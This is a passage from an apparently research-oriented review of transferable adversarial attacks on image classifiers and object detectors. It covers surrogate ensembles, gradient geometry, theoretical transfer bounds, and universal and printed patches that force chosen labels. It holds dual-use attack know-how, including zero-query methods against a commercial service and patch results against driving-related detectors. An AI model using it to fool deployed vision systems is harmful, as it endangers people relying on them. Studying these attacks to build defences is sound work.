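| ResNet-50 | 3% | 2% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 2% | 2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 1% | 1% | 11% |

The paper's main tables compare single-surrogate images with a distortion of about 23 to ensemble images with a distortion of about 30, and the higher distortion alone would favour the ensemble. The middle column, from an appendix, removes that advantage by using single-surrogate images with more distortion. The added distortion did not improve transfer from a single surrogate, so the ensemble's gain came from the extra networks.

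With a single surrogate, untargeted attacks transferred much better than targeted ones, which rarely produced the chosen label. The untargeted perturbations caused errors on 61% to 95% of images in the other networks, at a distortion of about 23. Random noise of the same strength left every network at least 66% accurate and never produced a target label.

The ensemble results partly overstate how well the label transfers to unfamiliar designs. When a ResNet was held out, two of the four surrogates were also ResNets, so the ResNet figures are closer to a test on a new version of a known design. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no close relative in the ensemble, so their figures are closer to a test on an unfamiliar design, and the label transferred least to them. But similarity between networks can't fully explain the results, because a perturbation trained on one ResNet alone produced the chosen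 label on another ResNet at most 5% of the time, hardly more often than one trained on VGG-16 alone.

With 100 images, the standard error is about 5 percentage points for a rate near 40% and 3 points for a rate near 11%. The differences among the three ResNets could be chance, but the gap between them and GoogLeNet is too large for that.

The distortion was also large by later standards. Limiting the change in each pixel value to 16 keeps the root mean square change at or below 16, but these ensemble images had almost twice that. The 46% rate therefore does not show how well the same method would work under that limit.

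### The test on Clarifai.com

Liu and colleagues also sent the commercial service Clarifai.com 100 targeted images computed on VGG-16 alone and 100 computed on every network except ResNet-152. The service returned labels unrelated to the true content for 57% of the first group and 76% of the second. It returned labels close to the target for 2% and 18%, respectively.

Clarifai.com had its own vocabulary, so the researchers had to judge which labels were close to the target, and they call the measure subjective. Some matches are easy to accept, such as "sea seal" and "ocean" for a pug with the target "sea lion", or "Buddha" and "temple" for a picture of rose hips with the target "stupa". Others depend more on the judge, such as "cherry", "branch" and "fruit" for a dog sled with the target "rose hip".

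A lenient judge would raise both figures, so the ninefold ratio is more informative than the 18%. But the two groups also differed in distortion, which was about 24 for the VGG-16 images and 31 for the ensemble images. The earlier table suggests that this difference matters little for a single surrogate, though nobody repeated that check on Clarifai.com. The researchers computed the ensemble images without using any output from the service, which makes this a zero-query attack.

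### The geometry of a chosen label

To find out why target labels fail to transfer, Liu and colleagues compared the networks' gradients. For each image, they computed the cosine of the angle between two networks' gradients, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The averages lay between 0.01 and 0.04, so they describe the gradients as almost orthogonal. A small step along one network's gradient changes another network's loss only roughly 1% to 4% as much as a step of the same length along that other network's own gradient.

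These cosines are small, but they are roughly 4 to 15 times the typical cosine between two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions, which is about 0.0026. The comparison is rough because neighbouring entries of a gradient are not independent. An attack on several networks can use this weak agreement between them.

Liu and colleagues next mapped the labels that each network gave to altered versions of one photograph of an anemone fish. They altered the photograph by varying amounts along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it, so each version is a point on a plane.

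On this plane, the region with the true label, "anemone fish", had nearly the same outline in all five networks. It was narrower along VGG-16's gradient than along the random direction. An untargeted attacker only has to get out of that region, and a path that leaves it for one network tends to leave it for the others. The exception was a small hole inside VGG-16's region, where only that network gave a wrong label. Perturbations that end in such a hole fool only the network that has it. In a separate test with tiny untargeted perturbations (distortion between 1.2 and 1.6), each surrogate misclassified every image while the other networks stayed 84% to 100% accurate.

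A targeted attack must make the network output one particular label, but the whole plane contained only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 labels, depending on the network. No mixture of the two directions could reach any of the others. This also explains why one-step targeted attacks fail, since they search only along a single line. When Liu and colleagues took a single gradient step towards a target label, they succeeded on at most 2% of images, even on the network that supplied the gradient.

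A second map of the same photograph followed the direction from the original to a targeted image computed on an ensemble of four surrogates, every network except ResNet-101. The surrogates' regions for the target label almost coincided. ResNet-101's region for that label had nearly the same centre but a much smaller area. A perturbation that only just enters the surrogates' regions will therefore miss ResNet-101's, but one near their common centre may hit it. Both maps show a single photograph, so they illustrate a mechanism but don't establish how common it is.

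A short calculation shows how averaging gradients can bring out a faint agreement. Suppose that the surrogates' gradients, scaled to equal length, have a cosine of $c$ with one another and a cosine of $a$ with the gradient of the held-out network. The average of $M$ of them then has a cosine with the held-out gradient of

$$a\,\sqrt{\frac{M}{1+(M-1)c}}$$

With $a$ and $c$ both at 0.03, the value is 0.03 for one surrogate, 0.057 for four, 0.10 for 16 and 0.14 for 64, and it cannot exceed $a/\sqrt{c}$, or 0.17. It grows because the parts of the gradients specific to each network point in unrelated directions and largely cancel, while the common part remains.

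This describes only one small step from the original image, where even the improved agreement is weak. One-step targeted attacks on the four-network ensembles had success rates of at most 1%, so the gain from an ensemble has to build up over many steps.

### Overfitting and shared features

The results resemble overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training data and then fails on new cases. Here the perturbation corresponds to the model, and the surrogate networks correspond to the training data. At the larger distortion, perturbations trained on one network had a success rate of 97% to 99% on that network and at most 5% on any other.

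If overfitting is the cause, adding networks should make the perturbation fit each surrogate less closely but work better on networks it wasn't trained on. That happened with GoogLeNet, which gave the target label on 97% of images when it was the only surrogate and on no more than 77% when it was one of four. Wang and colleagues also conclude from their benchmark that overfitting is the problem with SU, a targeted method that succeeded on 100% of images on its own surrogate but transferred poorly to other architectures.

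If overfitting limits transfer, an attacker should also gain by varying the surrogate, without adding another one. The evidence comes from per-image attacks on closed multimodal models, which answer in text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, so the percentages below are not comparable with target success rates on classifiers. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) describes a method that shows each surrogate several crops of the image and randomly switches off parts of the network during the attack. The paper reports a success rate of 81.4% with three surrogates and 60.0% with one, compared with 46.2% for an older method with three. Increasing the number of crops from 3 to 10 raised the average from 71.7% to 81.4% with the same surrogates. Other kinds of variation can therefore provide much of the benefit of an ensemble.

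Cancelling the peculiarities of each network helps only if the networks also have something in common. One sign that they do is that they make the same mistakes. When Liu and colleagues applied untargeted perturbations computed on VGG-16, pairs of networks that were both wrong gave the same wrong label in 13% to 40% of cases, even though 999 wrong labels were possible.

VGG-16 and ResNet-50 produced the same wrong label in 23% of cases. Part of this agreement could arise because both networks produce certain wrong labels often, since "jigsaw puzzle" alone made up 15% of VGG-16's errors and 12% of ResNet-50's. But if the two networks had produced their wrong labels independently, with the frequencies that Liu and colleagues list, they would have agreed less than 5% of the time. The networks seem to respond, at least sometimes, to the same features in the perturbed picture.

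A second sign comes from a different team's paper, *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which attacked up to 64 classifiers at once. As the number of surrogates grew, the perturbations looked more and more like the target object, so that one for "bird" began to show birds. The team takes this as evidence that large ensembles pick up features common to many networks. They judged the resemblance by looking at examples, and did not test whether removing the visible features would stop transfer. Still, a perturbation that must make dozens of networks predict the same label has few options other than adding features that all of them have learned to recognise.

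### Surrogates as a sample of networks

If a perturbation can overfit its surrogates, statistical learning theory should apply to it. The attacker fits the perturbation to a sample of networks and needs it to work on a new one, just as a model trained on a sample of images has to work on new images from the same source. Three works since 2024 have proved theorems based on this idea.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, begin with the loss averaged over all networks the attacker might meet, $L_P$, and the loss averaged over the $N$ surrogates, $L_E$. Their attack is untargeted, so a high loss is good for the attacker. They define the transferability error of a perturbed image $z$ as its shortfall from the best possible image $z^*$ within the budget:

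$$TE(z) = L_P(z^*) - L_P(z)$$

They show that this error is at most twice the largest gap between $L_P$ and $L_E$. So an attacker who does well on the surrogates also does well in general, if the surrogates represent the whole population.

For squared loss, they split $L_P(z)$ into two parts. If $f$ is a network's numerical output and $y$ is the correct answer, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big] = \big(\mathbb{E}[f]-y\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$$

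They call the first part vulnerability and the second diversity, and conclude that the surrogates should be both strong attackers and diverse.

The argument for diversity, in the sense of disagreement between networks, does not carry over to a targeted attack. An attacker who wants the output $t$ needs a low value of $\mathbb{E}[(f-t)^2]$, which equals $(\mathbb{E}[f]-t)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(f)$, so variance now makes the attack worse. For example, suppose the correct answer is 1, the attacker's target is −1, and the sign of the output decides the label. If every network outputs −1, all are fooled, and the average squared distance is 4 from the correct answer and 0 from the target. If half the networks output −4 and half output 2, only half are fooled, but the average squared distance rises to 13 from the correct answer and 9 from the target. The second attack therefore looks better only when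 judged by distance from the correct answer.

Disagreement about the finished image is thus a poor aim for someone who wants one particular label from every network. Variety among the surrogates can still help for another reason, which Yao and colleagues' main theorem captures. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$TE(z) \le 4\mathcal{R}_N + \sqrt{\frac{18\gamma\beta^2}{N}\,\ln\frac{2^{2+1/\gamma}\,H^{1/\alpha}}{\delta}}$$

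$\mathcal{R}_N$ measures how flexibly perturbed images can fit the $N$ surrogates, $\beta$ is the largest possible loss, $\alpha$ is a constant above 1, and $\gamma = \alpha/(\alpha-1)$. $H$ measures how strongly the surrogates' weights depend on one another. It equals 1 if the weights are independent and grows as they become more alike, so ten near-copies of a network help much less than ten separate ones. The theorem assumes that the loss has an upper limit, which ordinary cross-entropy lacks, and that the victim's weights come from the same distribution as the surrogates'. An appendix discusses victims from another distribution.

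Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, object to the assumption of a common source. Someone who attacks many copies of ResNet-50 learns about ResNet-50, and a vision transformer trained on the same images is not another draw from that population. They therefore write the expected loss on the victim, $R_T$, as the loss on the surrogate population, $R_S$, plus a gap. Here a low loss means success, and they state that the analysis also covers targeted attacks. Their bound has the form

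$$R_T(x) \le \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\hat R_S(x+\epsilon) + \frac{1}{c_1}D(P_T\,\|\,P_S) + c_2 r + \varepsilon_K$$

The first term is the average loss on the actual surrogates at the worst point near the perturbed image $x$, so minimizing it favors flat regions, as Chen and colleagues' method does. $D$ is the discrepancy between the victim's population $P_T$ and the surrogates' population $P_S$, $r$ is an upper bound on the loss on the surrogate population, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants. $\varepsilon_K$ is the uncertainty from having only $K$ surrogates.

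In the simplest version, $D$ is the largest difference in average loss between the two populations, over all perturbed images that work on the surrogates. Nobody can compute it without access to the victim. With this definition, the bound is close to a restatement of the problem: an attack transfers if attacks that work on the surrogates also work on the victim. The bound is useful because it separates the error from using a limited number of surrogates, $\varepsilon_K$, from the difference between the populations, $D$. Adding surrogates from the same population reduces $\varepsilon_K$ but does not change $D$.

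To keep $D$ small against an unknown victim, Zheng and colleagues use four types of surrogate: convolutional networks and transformer-like networks, each with and without adversarial training. Within each type, they save several versions of the weights during training, which adds variety with little extra computation. The attack then goes through the surrogates one at a time. For each, it finds the small change to the image that most harms the attack on that network, then improves the image from that worse position. They report better per-image results than 23 earlier methods, for both untargeted and targeted attacks.

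Liu and colleagues (2024) base their theorem on the most optimistic assumption, that the surrogates are independent draws from the same population as the victim. They also assume that the image computed on $T$ surrogates approaches the best possible image as $T$ grows. The excess loss then shrinks in proportion to $D_x/(2T)$, where $D_x$ is the number of pixel values. They note that their own networks, all public and trained on ImageNet, are not strictly independent, and that the theorem is only a sign of convergence.

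None of these results can predict a success rate. The table shows each result worked out with realistic numbers, for 64 surrogates and an image with 150,528 pixel values.

| Theory | Assumption about the networks | Result with 64 surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | Surrogates may depend on one another; victim from the same distribution | Second term about 1.2 in the best case, when the largest possible error is 1 |
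| Zheng and colleagues | Surrogates drawn independently; victim may differ | Sampling term about 20, when the largest possible loss is 1 |
| Liu and colleagues (2024) | Surrogates and victim drawn independently from one population | Average excess loss about 1,200, when measured losses range from 0 to 10 |

The best case in the first row assumes independent surrogates, a 95% confidence level and $\gamma$ close to 1. The second row sets the radius $\rho$ equal to the perturbation budget. In all three cases, the bound is larger than any value that could occur, so it does not guarantee that the attack works at all. The theories are useful for predicting the direction of effects. They imply that more networks help, that dependence between the networks reduces the benefit, and that no number of networks makes up for leaving the victim's kind of model out of the sample.

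All three also deal with one image at a time. An attacker making a universal perturbation samples images as well as networks, and using more images does not make up for using few networks.

### How success grows with the ensemble

The longest measured curve for chosen labels comes from Liu and colleagues (2024). They collected 64 public ImageNet classifiers from 26 families, including old convolutional networks and recent transformers, and drew random ensembles of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. Their seven victims included Swin, ConvNeXt and ResNeXt models, which were not among the surrogate families. They computed per-image perturbations for 100 photographs and five target classes (cat, car, ship, deer and bird), with a budget of 8. The target success rate followed

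$$\mathrm{TSR} \approx \alpha \log T + C$$

where $T$ is the number of surrogates, $\alpha$ depends on the victim, and $C$ depends on details such as the target. Under this rule, each doubling adds the same number of percentage points. If one surrogate gave 10% and each doubling added 8 points, to take invented figures, two surrogates would give 18% and 64 would give 58%. The step from 32 to 64 would add no more than the step from one to two.

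The rule must eventually fail, because a logarithm grows without limit and a success rate cannot exceed 100%. In an untargeted test, the researchers had to cut the budget to 2 to see the trend, because success otherwise reached the ceiling too soon. The fit is also loose. The reported mean squared errors correspond to typical deviations of 5 to 6 percentage points, and results for small ensembles varied widely depending on which networks they contained.

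With so many networks, the method of combining them starts to matter. Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the averaged gradient of the ordinary momentum attack shrank towards zero as the number of surrogates approached 30, because the individual gradients cancelled. This shrinkage is expected when gradients are nearly perpendicular. The momentum attack still improved with more surrogates, but the steady logarithmic gain appeared only with methods that reduce conflict between gradients, such as Chen and colleagues' Common Weakness Attack. With one such method, attacks targeting "car" and "ship" succeeded on 58% to 79% of images across three victim models, changing no pixel value by more than 8. The 2016 attack reached 46% at best, with an average distortion nearly four times as large.

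Success rises even more steeply for object detectors, but under easier conditions for the attacker. In *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, Cai, Tan and Asif used per-image perturbations with a budget of 10 to make a detector report a chosen object in place of the real one. Averaged over five victims, success was 28.7% with one surrogate, 48.7% with two, 57.4% with three, 66.3% with four and 67.7% with five. However, this was not a zero-query attack. The attacker could test the image on the victim up to five times and adjust how heavily each surrogate was weighted in response, and each added surrogate gave the attacker one more weight to adjust. Without that feedback, two surrogates averaged 27.9%, no better than one. The increase from one surrogate to two may therefore come more from the queries than from the second network.

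| Study | Perturbation and aim | Surrogates | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues (2016) | per-image, targeted, classifiers | 1 → 4 | at most 5% → 11–46% |
| Liu and colleagues (2024) | per-image, targeted, classifiers | 1 → 64 | equal gain per doubling |
| Cai and colleagues | per-image, targeted, detectors, with queries | 1 → 5 | 28.7% → 67.7% |
| *One Attack to Fool Them All* | per-image, closed multimodal models | 1 → 3 | 60.0% → 81.4% |
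| Huang and colleagues | universal, untargeted, CLIP models | 1 → pool of 16 | 48.4% → 66.9% |

Only the last row concerns universal perturbations, and those were untargeted. The curves for chosen labels all come from per-image perturbations. A universal perturbation has to work on many images as well as many networks within the same budget, so it may gain less from each added network, or stop gaining sooner.

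### Number or diversity?

These curves do not separate the effect of the number of surrogates from that of their diversity. When Liu and colleagues (2024) doubled an ensemble by drawing at random from 26 families, they usually added new families too. Cai and colleagues added a different type of detector each time. Yao and colleagues attacked a small ResNet with up to 18 simple networks, and success rose as they added more. But they added fully connected networks first and convolutional ones later. The convolutional networks were more similar to the victim, so the later gains may be due as much to that similarity as to the number of networks. In the same experiments, their measure of diversity, a variance, was 10 to 100 times smaller than the loss, too small to account for much of the improvement.

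In the 2016 results, each ensemble had four surrogates, but success on the held-out network ranged from 11% to 46% depending on the network. Success roughly tracked how closely the held-out network's gradients aligned with those of its surrogates. GoogLeNet had the lowest average cosine with its four surrogates, about 0.013, followed by VGG-16 at 0.02 and the ResNets at 0.023 to 0.025. This is weak evidence, because it covers only five networks, the cosines are rounded to two decimals, and GoogLeNet was also the hardest to fool when it was in the ensemble. But the pattern is what one would expect if covering the victim's own weaknesses matters more than the number of surrogates.

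*Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* also compares attacks by how many networks they use overall and how many they use at each step. An ordinary momentum attack on four surrogates had an average success rate of 45.2% on eight victims, and one restricted to three surrogates had 40.6%. A selective attack that drew on all four but used only three at each step also reached 45.2%. With two at each step it reached 44.4%, in 3.1 minutes instead of 5.4. These figures are probably for untargeted attacks, since they include 30% on a vision transformer on which Wang and colleagues' basic targeted attack had no success. A network seems to help almost as much when the attacker uses it at only some steps, which reduces the computation needed to use a large and varied pool.

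An attacker who can use only a few surrogates must decide which ones to include. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) presents a selection method for universal patterns against object detectors. The method computes the cosine similarity between the gradients of every pair of candidate detectors and starts with the least similar pair. It then repeatedly adds the candidate whose highest similarity to any detector already chosen is lowest, until the ensemble is full.

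By the formula for averaged gradients, lowering the similarity among the surrogates, $c$, should improve the result only if their similarity to the victim, $a$, stays the same. The improvement is much larger in a large ensemble than in a small one. With $a$ at 0.03, reducing $c$ from 0.03 to 0.01 raises the agreement with the victim from 0.057 to 0.059 for four surrogates, but from 0.14 to 0.19 for 64. Selecting surrogates by $c$ alone can also go wrong, because a network that resembles neither the other surrogates nor any likely victim will score as the most diverse candidate. Zheng and colleagues' four types avoid this problem because a victim might plausibly belong to one of them. For an attacker limited to a few base networks, Wang and colleagues recommend generating varied versions of them as a compromise between diversity and the resources needed for training, though by Zheng and colleagues'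 reasoning such versions will cover an unfamiliar architecture poorly.

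## Does a patch trained on some networks control another?

For a universal patch, Brown and colleagues tested in 2017 how well a chosen label, "toaster", carries over to an unseen network.

### The toaster patch on a fifth network

They used five ImageNet classifiers (Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG-16 and VGG-19) and compared four things that an attacker might paste into a picture:

- a patch trained and tested on a single network
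- a patch trained on all five networks and tested on the same five
- a patch trained on four networks and tested on the fifth
- an ordinary picture of a toaster

For each patch size, the patch was pasted at random positions in 400 random test images. Only the results for the patch trained on four networks measure transfer. The picture of a toaster is a control, because a classifier that outputs "toaster" when a toaster is in view is correct.

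Brown and colleagues plotted success against patch size but gave no success rates in the text. They report that their patches were far more effective than the toaster picture. They also report that a patch must be much larger to reliably produce a chosen label on an unseen network, at any position, than to cause any error on a single image in a known network. With 400 images per size, the standard error of each point is at most 2.5 percentage points, so sampling error would not explain a wide gap between two curves.

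The held-out network still had much in common with the surrogates, since all five networks were trained on the same data with the same 1,000 labels. Two are versions of VGG, and Xception is based on Inception, so only ResNet-50 lacks a closely related architecture among the other four. The paper doesn't say which network was held out. The experiment also tested only one target label, "toaster", and other labels may be easier or harder to impose.

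### ImageNet-Patch

Pintor and colleagues report the numbers that the toaster experiment lacks. Each of their ten patches covers about 5% of the image and targets a different class. The targets are soap dispenser, cornet, plate, banana, cup, typewriter keyboard, electric guitar, hair spray, sock and cellular phone. They pasted each patch, at a random angle and position, into the same 5,000 test images.

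They tested 127 networks and reported detailed results for 15, including the three surrogates. The table gives percentages averaged over the ten patches. "Top ten" means the target was among the network's ten most probable labels.

| Network | Accuracy without patch | Accuracy with patch | Target success rate | Target in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (surrogate) | 56.2 | 11.3 | 25.6 | 61.3 |
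| ResNet18 (surrogate) | 69.7 | 28.9 | 43.1 | 83.9 |
| SqueezeNet (surrogate) | 58.0 | 9.4 | 61.0 | 92.6 |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7 | 46.9 | 9.0 | 48.2 |
| MobileNet | 73.7 | 54.1 | 1.7 | 14.1 |
| Inception v3 | 69.6 | 41.2 | 10.6 | 42.6 |
| Three with adversarial training | 53.5–64.1 | 38.5–49.5 | 0.3–0.5 | 3.4–5.1 |
| Three trained to withstand ordinary image changes | 56.6–76.9 | 19.1–63.2 | 2.0–9.3 | 18.1–33.0 |
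| Three trained on much more data | 73.5–83.8 | 50.7–77.4 | 0.8–10.4 | 12.5–49.1 |

Target success averaged 43% on the surrogates and 4% on the 12 held-out networks. The test set is large, so sampling error is small. For GoogLeNet, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points even counting only the 5,000 distinct images. The choice of targets and networks adds more uncertainty.

The top-ten figures show that the patches did make the target more probable on the unseen networks. If the labels were equally common, a given label would be in the top ten for about 1% of unpatched images. With the patch, GoogLeNet put the target in its top ten for 48% of images but ranked it first for only 9%. A larger patch might have made the target come first more often, which would fit the toaster experiment, but Pintor and colleagues kept the size fixed.

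The patches rarely produced the target label on networks that had undergone adversarial training, which prepares a network for faint perturbations. Their success rate was 0.3% to 0.5%, barely above the 0.1% that a blank patch would score from images that really show the target. The patches still caused other errors, lowering accuracy on these networks by 13 to 16 points, compared with 20 to 28 points on the three ordinary held-out networks.

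Any square pasted over a picture can hide the object, so some of the lost accuracy is not due to the optimisation. Pintor and colleagues therefore repeated the test on all 127 networks with randomly generated patches. Across the networks, accuracy with a random patch was close to a linear function of accuracy without one. The relation was weaker with the optimised patches, and adversarially trained networks kept more of their accuracy than expected from the general trend.

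The networks trained on more data are a partial test of whether the patch transfers across training sets. One of them gave the target label on 10.4% of images, about as often as Inception v3, and another on 0.8%, so extra data alone does not explain which networks resisted the patch.

### Why the two experiments differ

Brown and colleagues found that a large enough patch trained on four networks could control a fifth, but Pintor and colleagues found that their patches rarely controlled a network they weren't trained on. The two experiments differed in several ways, and no study has varied these one at a time.

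Size is the most obvious difference. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, shrank the "plate" patch from ImageNet-Patch and tested it on images that the network had classified correctly. They counted every error, whether or not the network answered "plate". With the patch at random positions, halving its side from 50 to 25 pixels cut the error rate from 39% to 19% on ResNet-50 and from 48% to 35% on MobileNet-V2. A patch with a quarter of the area thus still caused about half to three quarters as many errors. These figures may overstate the effect of size, because the ImageNet-Patch patches were optimised only at 50 pixels, and a patch trained at 25 pixels might do better.

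The ImageNet-Patch patches were also weak on their own surrogates. AlexNet, one of those surrogates, gave the target label on only 26% of new images. With only 20 training images, a patch may depend on the backgrounds in those images, in which case the failure on GoogLeNet reflects poor transfer to new images as well as to a new network. The choice of surrogates may also have mattered. AlexNet and SqueezeNet are old or very small designs, whereas most of the networks in the toaster experiment had a relative in the ensemble.

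Labarbarie, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Transport Based Adversarial Patch to Leverage Large Scale Attack Transferability*, used Brown and colleagues' objective and 40,000 images to train patches on one network at a time. The patches covered 10% to 16% of the picture. Those trained on one older convolutional network made other older convolutional networks assign the chosen label to 37% of images, over three times the rate on GoogLeNet and Inception v3 in ImageNet-Patch. Because these patches used only one surrogate, the low rates in ImageNet-Patch are probably due more to patch size, training images or the choice of networks than to too few surrogates.

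The patch's position also affects these comparisons. Kimhi and colleagues used a segmentation model, which labels each pixel of a picture, to find the main object and put the "plate" patch over it. This raised errors on ResNet-50 from 39% to 46% without querying the victim. They also tried a dense grid of positions, and for 84% of images at least one position caused an error. An attacker would have to query the victim with many placements of the patch to find that position. Labarbarie and colleagues kept their patches away from the centre of the image to avoid hiding the object, which makes their 37% more impressive.

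### Matching features instead of a label

A patch trained to maximise the target's probability may exploit details of one network's final layer. Labarbarie and colleagues tried to avoid this by working on the features, the vector of numbers that a network computes just before it chooses a label. The feature vectors of photographs from one class form a cloud of points. The method adjusts the patch until the feature vectors of patched images of all kinds form a cloud like that of the target class.

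To measure the distance between two clouds, they use optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to move one distribution of mass onto another. For two clouds of $n$ points each, the squared Wasserstein distance is

$$W_2^2 = \min_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|u_i - v_{\pi(i)}\|^2$$

where the $u_i$ are the features of the patched images, the $v_i$ are the features of real images of the target class, and $\pi$ is a way of pairing them. In one dimension, the cheapest pairing matches the points in order. If the patched images have features 0, 1 and 5, and the target images have 2, 3 and 4, the pairs are 0–2, 1–3 and 5–4, and the distance is $(4+4+1)/3 = 3$. A faster version, the sliced distance, projects both clouds onto 500 random lines and averages the one-dimensional results. The full objective adds a penalty for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which are hard to print.

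An earlier method pulled all the patched images towards the features of one target image, and its success depends heavily on which image is chosen. With the vision transformer Swin-T as the surrogate, three different target images gave average success rates of 8.3%, 1.7% and 0.1%. The distribution method avoids this choice, but it requires many images of the target class.

Labarbarie and colleagues tested both objectives with nine target labels and one surrogate at a time. The table gives the target success rate on victim networks from six groups. "Features" is the exact optimal-transport method, and "label" is Brown and colleagues' objective. ConvNeXt is a recent convolutional design, and DeiT and Swin are vision transformers.

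| Surrogate | Objective | Older convolutional | ResNet-50, newer training | EfficientNet | ConvNeXt | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real object pasted in) | – | 2.9 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Older convolutional | label | 36.6 | 9.6 | 5.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Older convolutional | features | 39.7 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| EfficientNet | label | 37.3 | 10.1 | 29.9 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 4.3 |
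| EfficientNet | features | 35.1 | 10.5 | 32.0 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Swin | label | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| Swin | features | 20.6 | 17.9 | 8.1 | 17.7 | 13.6 | 49.1 |
| Adversarially trained | label | 43.1 | 11.7 | 16.7 | 3.4 | 20.1 | 5.2 |
| Adversarially trained | features | 39.8 | 10.7 | 17.4 | 3.5 | 19.9 | 5.3 |

The new objective made a large difference only with some surrogates. It raised the average success of Swin-trained patches on the five other groups from 1.3% to 15.6%, but the average for EfficientNet-trained patches fell slightly, from 12.6% to 11.9%. Swin patches trained with the label objective did no better on most other networks than a real object pasted into the picture.

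Adversarially trained surrogates were useful with either objective. Patches trained on them with the label objective made older convolutional networks give the target label on 43% of images and DeiT on 20%, but rarely controlled ConvNeXt or Swin. One of the two adversarially trained surrogates was a DeiT, so the 20% partly reflects transfer within the same model family. Patches trained on Swin made adversarially trained victims give the target label on only 0.7% of images, which agrees with ImageNet-Patch.

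A familiar architecture does not guarantee transfer. Patches trained on older convolutional networks succeeded on 36.6% of images when tested on networks in that group, which includes an ordinary ResNet-50, but on only 9.6% when tested on ResNet-50s trained with newer methods. The changes in training seem to have reduced transfer.

Labarbarie and colleagues also tested whether an ensemble could make up for using old surrogates. They trained patches on up to four older convolutional networks, starting with ResNet-50 and adding ResNet-34, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 in turn. Success on ConvNeXt and Swin did not increase significantly. Zheng and colleagues' theory predicts this result when new surrogates come from the same population as the old ones and the victim does not.

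The highest averages in the paper, 21% to 23%, warrant some caution because Labarbarie and colleagues chose the best surrogate family for each method by comparing success on the victims, and because the averages include victims from the surrogate's own family. Their advice to train on Swin may well carry over to new victims, but they did not test it on networks outside the comparison.

### Patch studies from 2025 and 2026

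Recent work covers newer architectures and more tasks, but much of it does not test whether a patch can make a held-out classifier output a chosen label. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) appears to come closest. It reports target success above 99% with 64-pixel patches on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and several vision transformers, and describes the attack as black-box.

However, they train a generator to maximise the victim's own probability for the target label. The method needs at least the victim's outputs during training, and ordinary backpropagation would also need its weights. A separate ResNet-50 only determines where to put the patch. The 99% therefore applies to patches fitted to each victim and is weak evidence about zero-query transfer. Small patches also depended heavily on position. Against the transformer ViT-B/16, a 32-pixel patch covering about 2%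 of the image succeeded on 98.4% of images when placed where ResNet-50 indicated, but on 2.7% when placed at random.

*Vision Transformers* (2025) tests patches trained on convolutional object detectors against transformer classifiers and reports that they transfer. It leaves a comparison with random-noise patches to future work. Without that comparison, we can't separate the effect of the trained pattern from the effect of covering part of the picture.

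Detectors seem easier to disrupt across models, but the attacker usually wants them to miss an object rather than report a chosen label. In *T-SEA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained a patch on one detector, YOLO v2. During training, they varied the images, randomly altered the network's internal connections and masked parts of the patch, much as developers do to stop a network from overfitting. The patch reduced average precision on seven other detectors to 9.2, compared with 36.5 for an older patch method. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also reports that patches trained on two detectors substantially degraded unseen ones.

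For segmentation, by contrast, *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) concludes that a patch is of practical use only against the model it was trained on, even though the patches did work on new images. The paper tested convolutional and transformer models on street scenes, with a random-noise patch as the baseline. Success in disrupting one kind of vision model therefore doesn't predict success in disrupting another, let alone in targeted control.

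### Printed patches

Brown and colleagues trained the patch on several networks, including VGG-16, the one the printed sticker fooled in the banana photograph. They then tested it on an unknown model, using Demitasse, an image-recognition app for phones. They found "some transferability", but only when the patch took up a significant fraction of the picture, more than the sticker beside the banana did. They gave no success rate. They had not adjusted the patch's colours for printing, and suggest that this may be why it worked less well than in the digital tests. Because the app's model was also unknown, the weaker result could come from the colours, the change of model, or both.

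To measure the effect of printing separately, Labarbarie and colleagues printed patches with the target "bird house", scanned them and pasted the scans into digital images. The success rate of their patch, trained on Swin-T and averaged over the groups of victims, fell by more than a third, from 20.0% to 12.6%. A patch trained on the same surrogate with Brown and colleagues' objective rarely succeeded even before printing, and its rate fell from 1.3% to 1.1%.

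They also filmed a banana, a cup and a keyboard while moving a printed patch around each object. The exact optimal-transport patch produced "bird house" in 29.3% of cases and the sliced version in 23.4%. The method that aims at one target image reached 9.3%, and all the others stayed below 2%. These rates cannot be compared directly with those for the scans, because the objects and viewing conditions differ. The test covers one target label and three objects, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the evidence is weaker than the number of frames suggests.

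Success depended on viewing angle: in a test beside the cup, the exact version of the patch succeeded in 14.8% of cases when upright and about 7% when turned by 45 degrees. Labarbarie and colleagues had rotated the patch by no more than 10 degrees in the plane of the picture during training, so a wider range might have helped. Dimmer light reduced success only to 12.6%. The researchers conclude that an attacker can influence real-world classifiers without knowing their architecture or weights. The scenes were real, but the classifiers were public research models trained on ImageNet, so the experiment doesn't test a commercial system with unknown labels or pre-processing.

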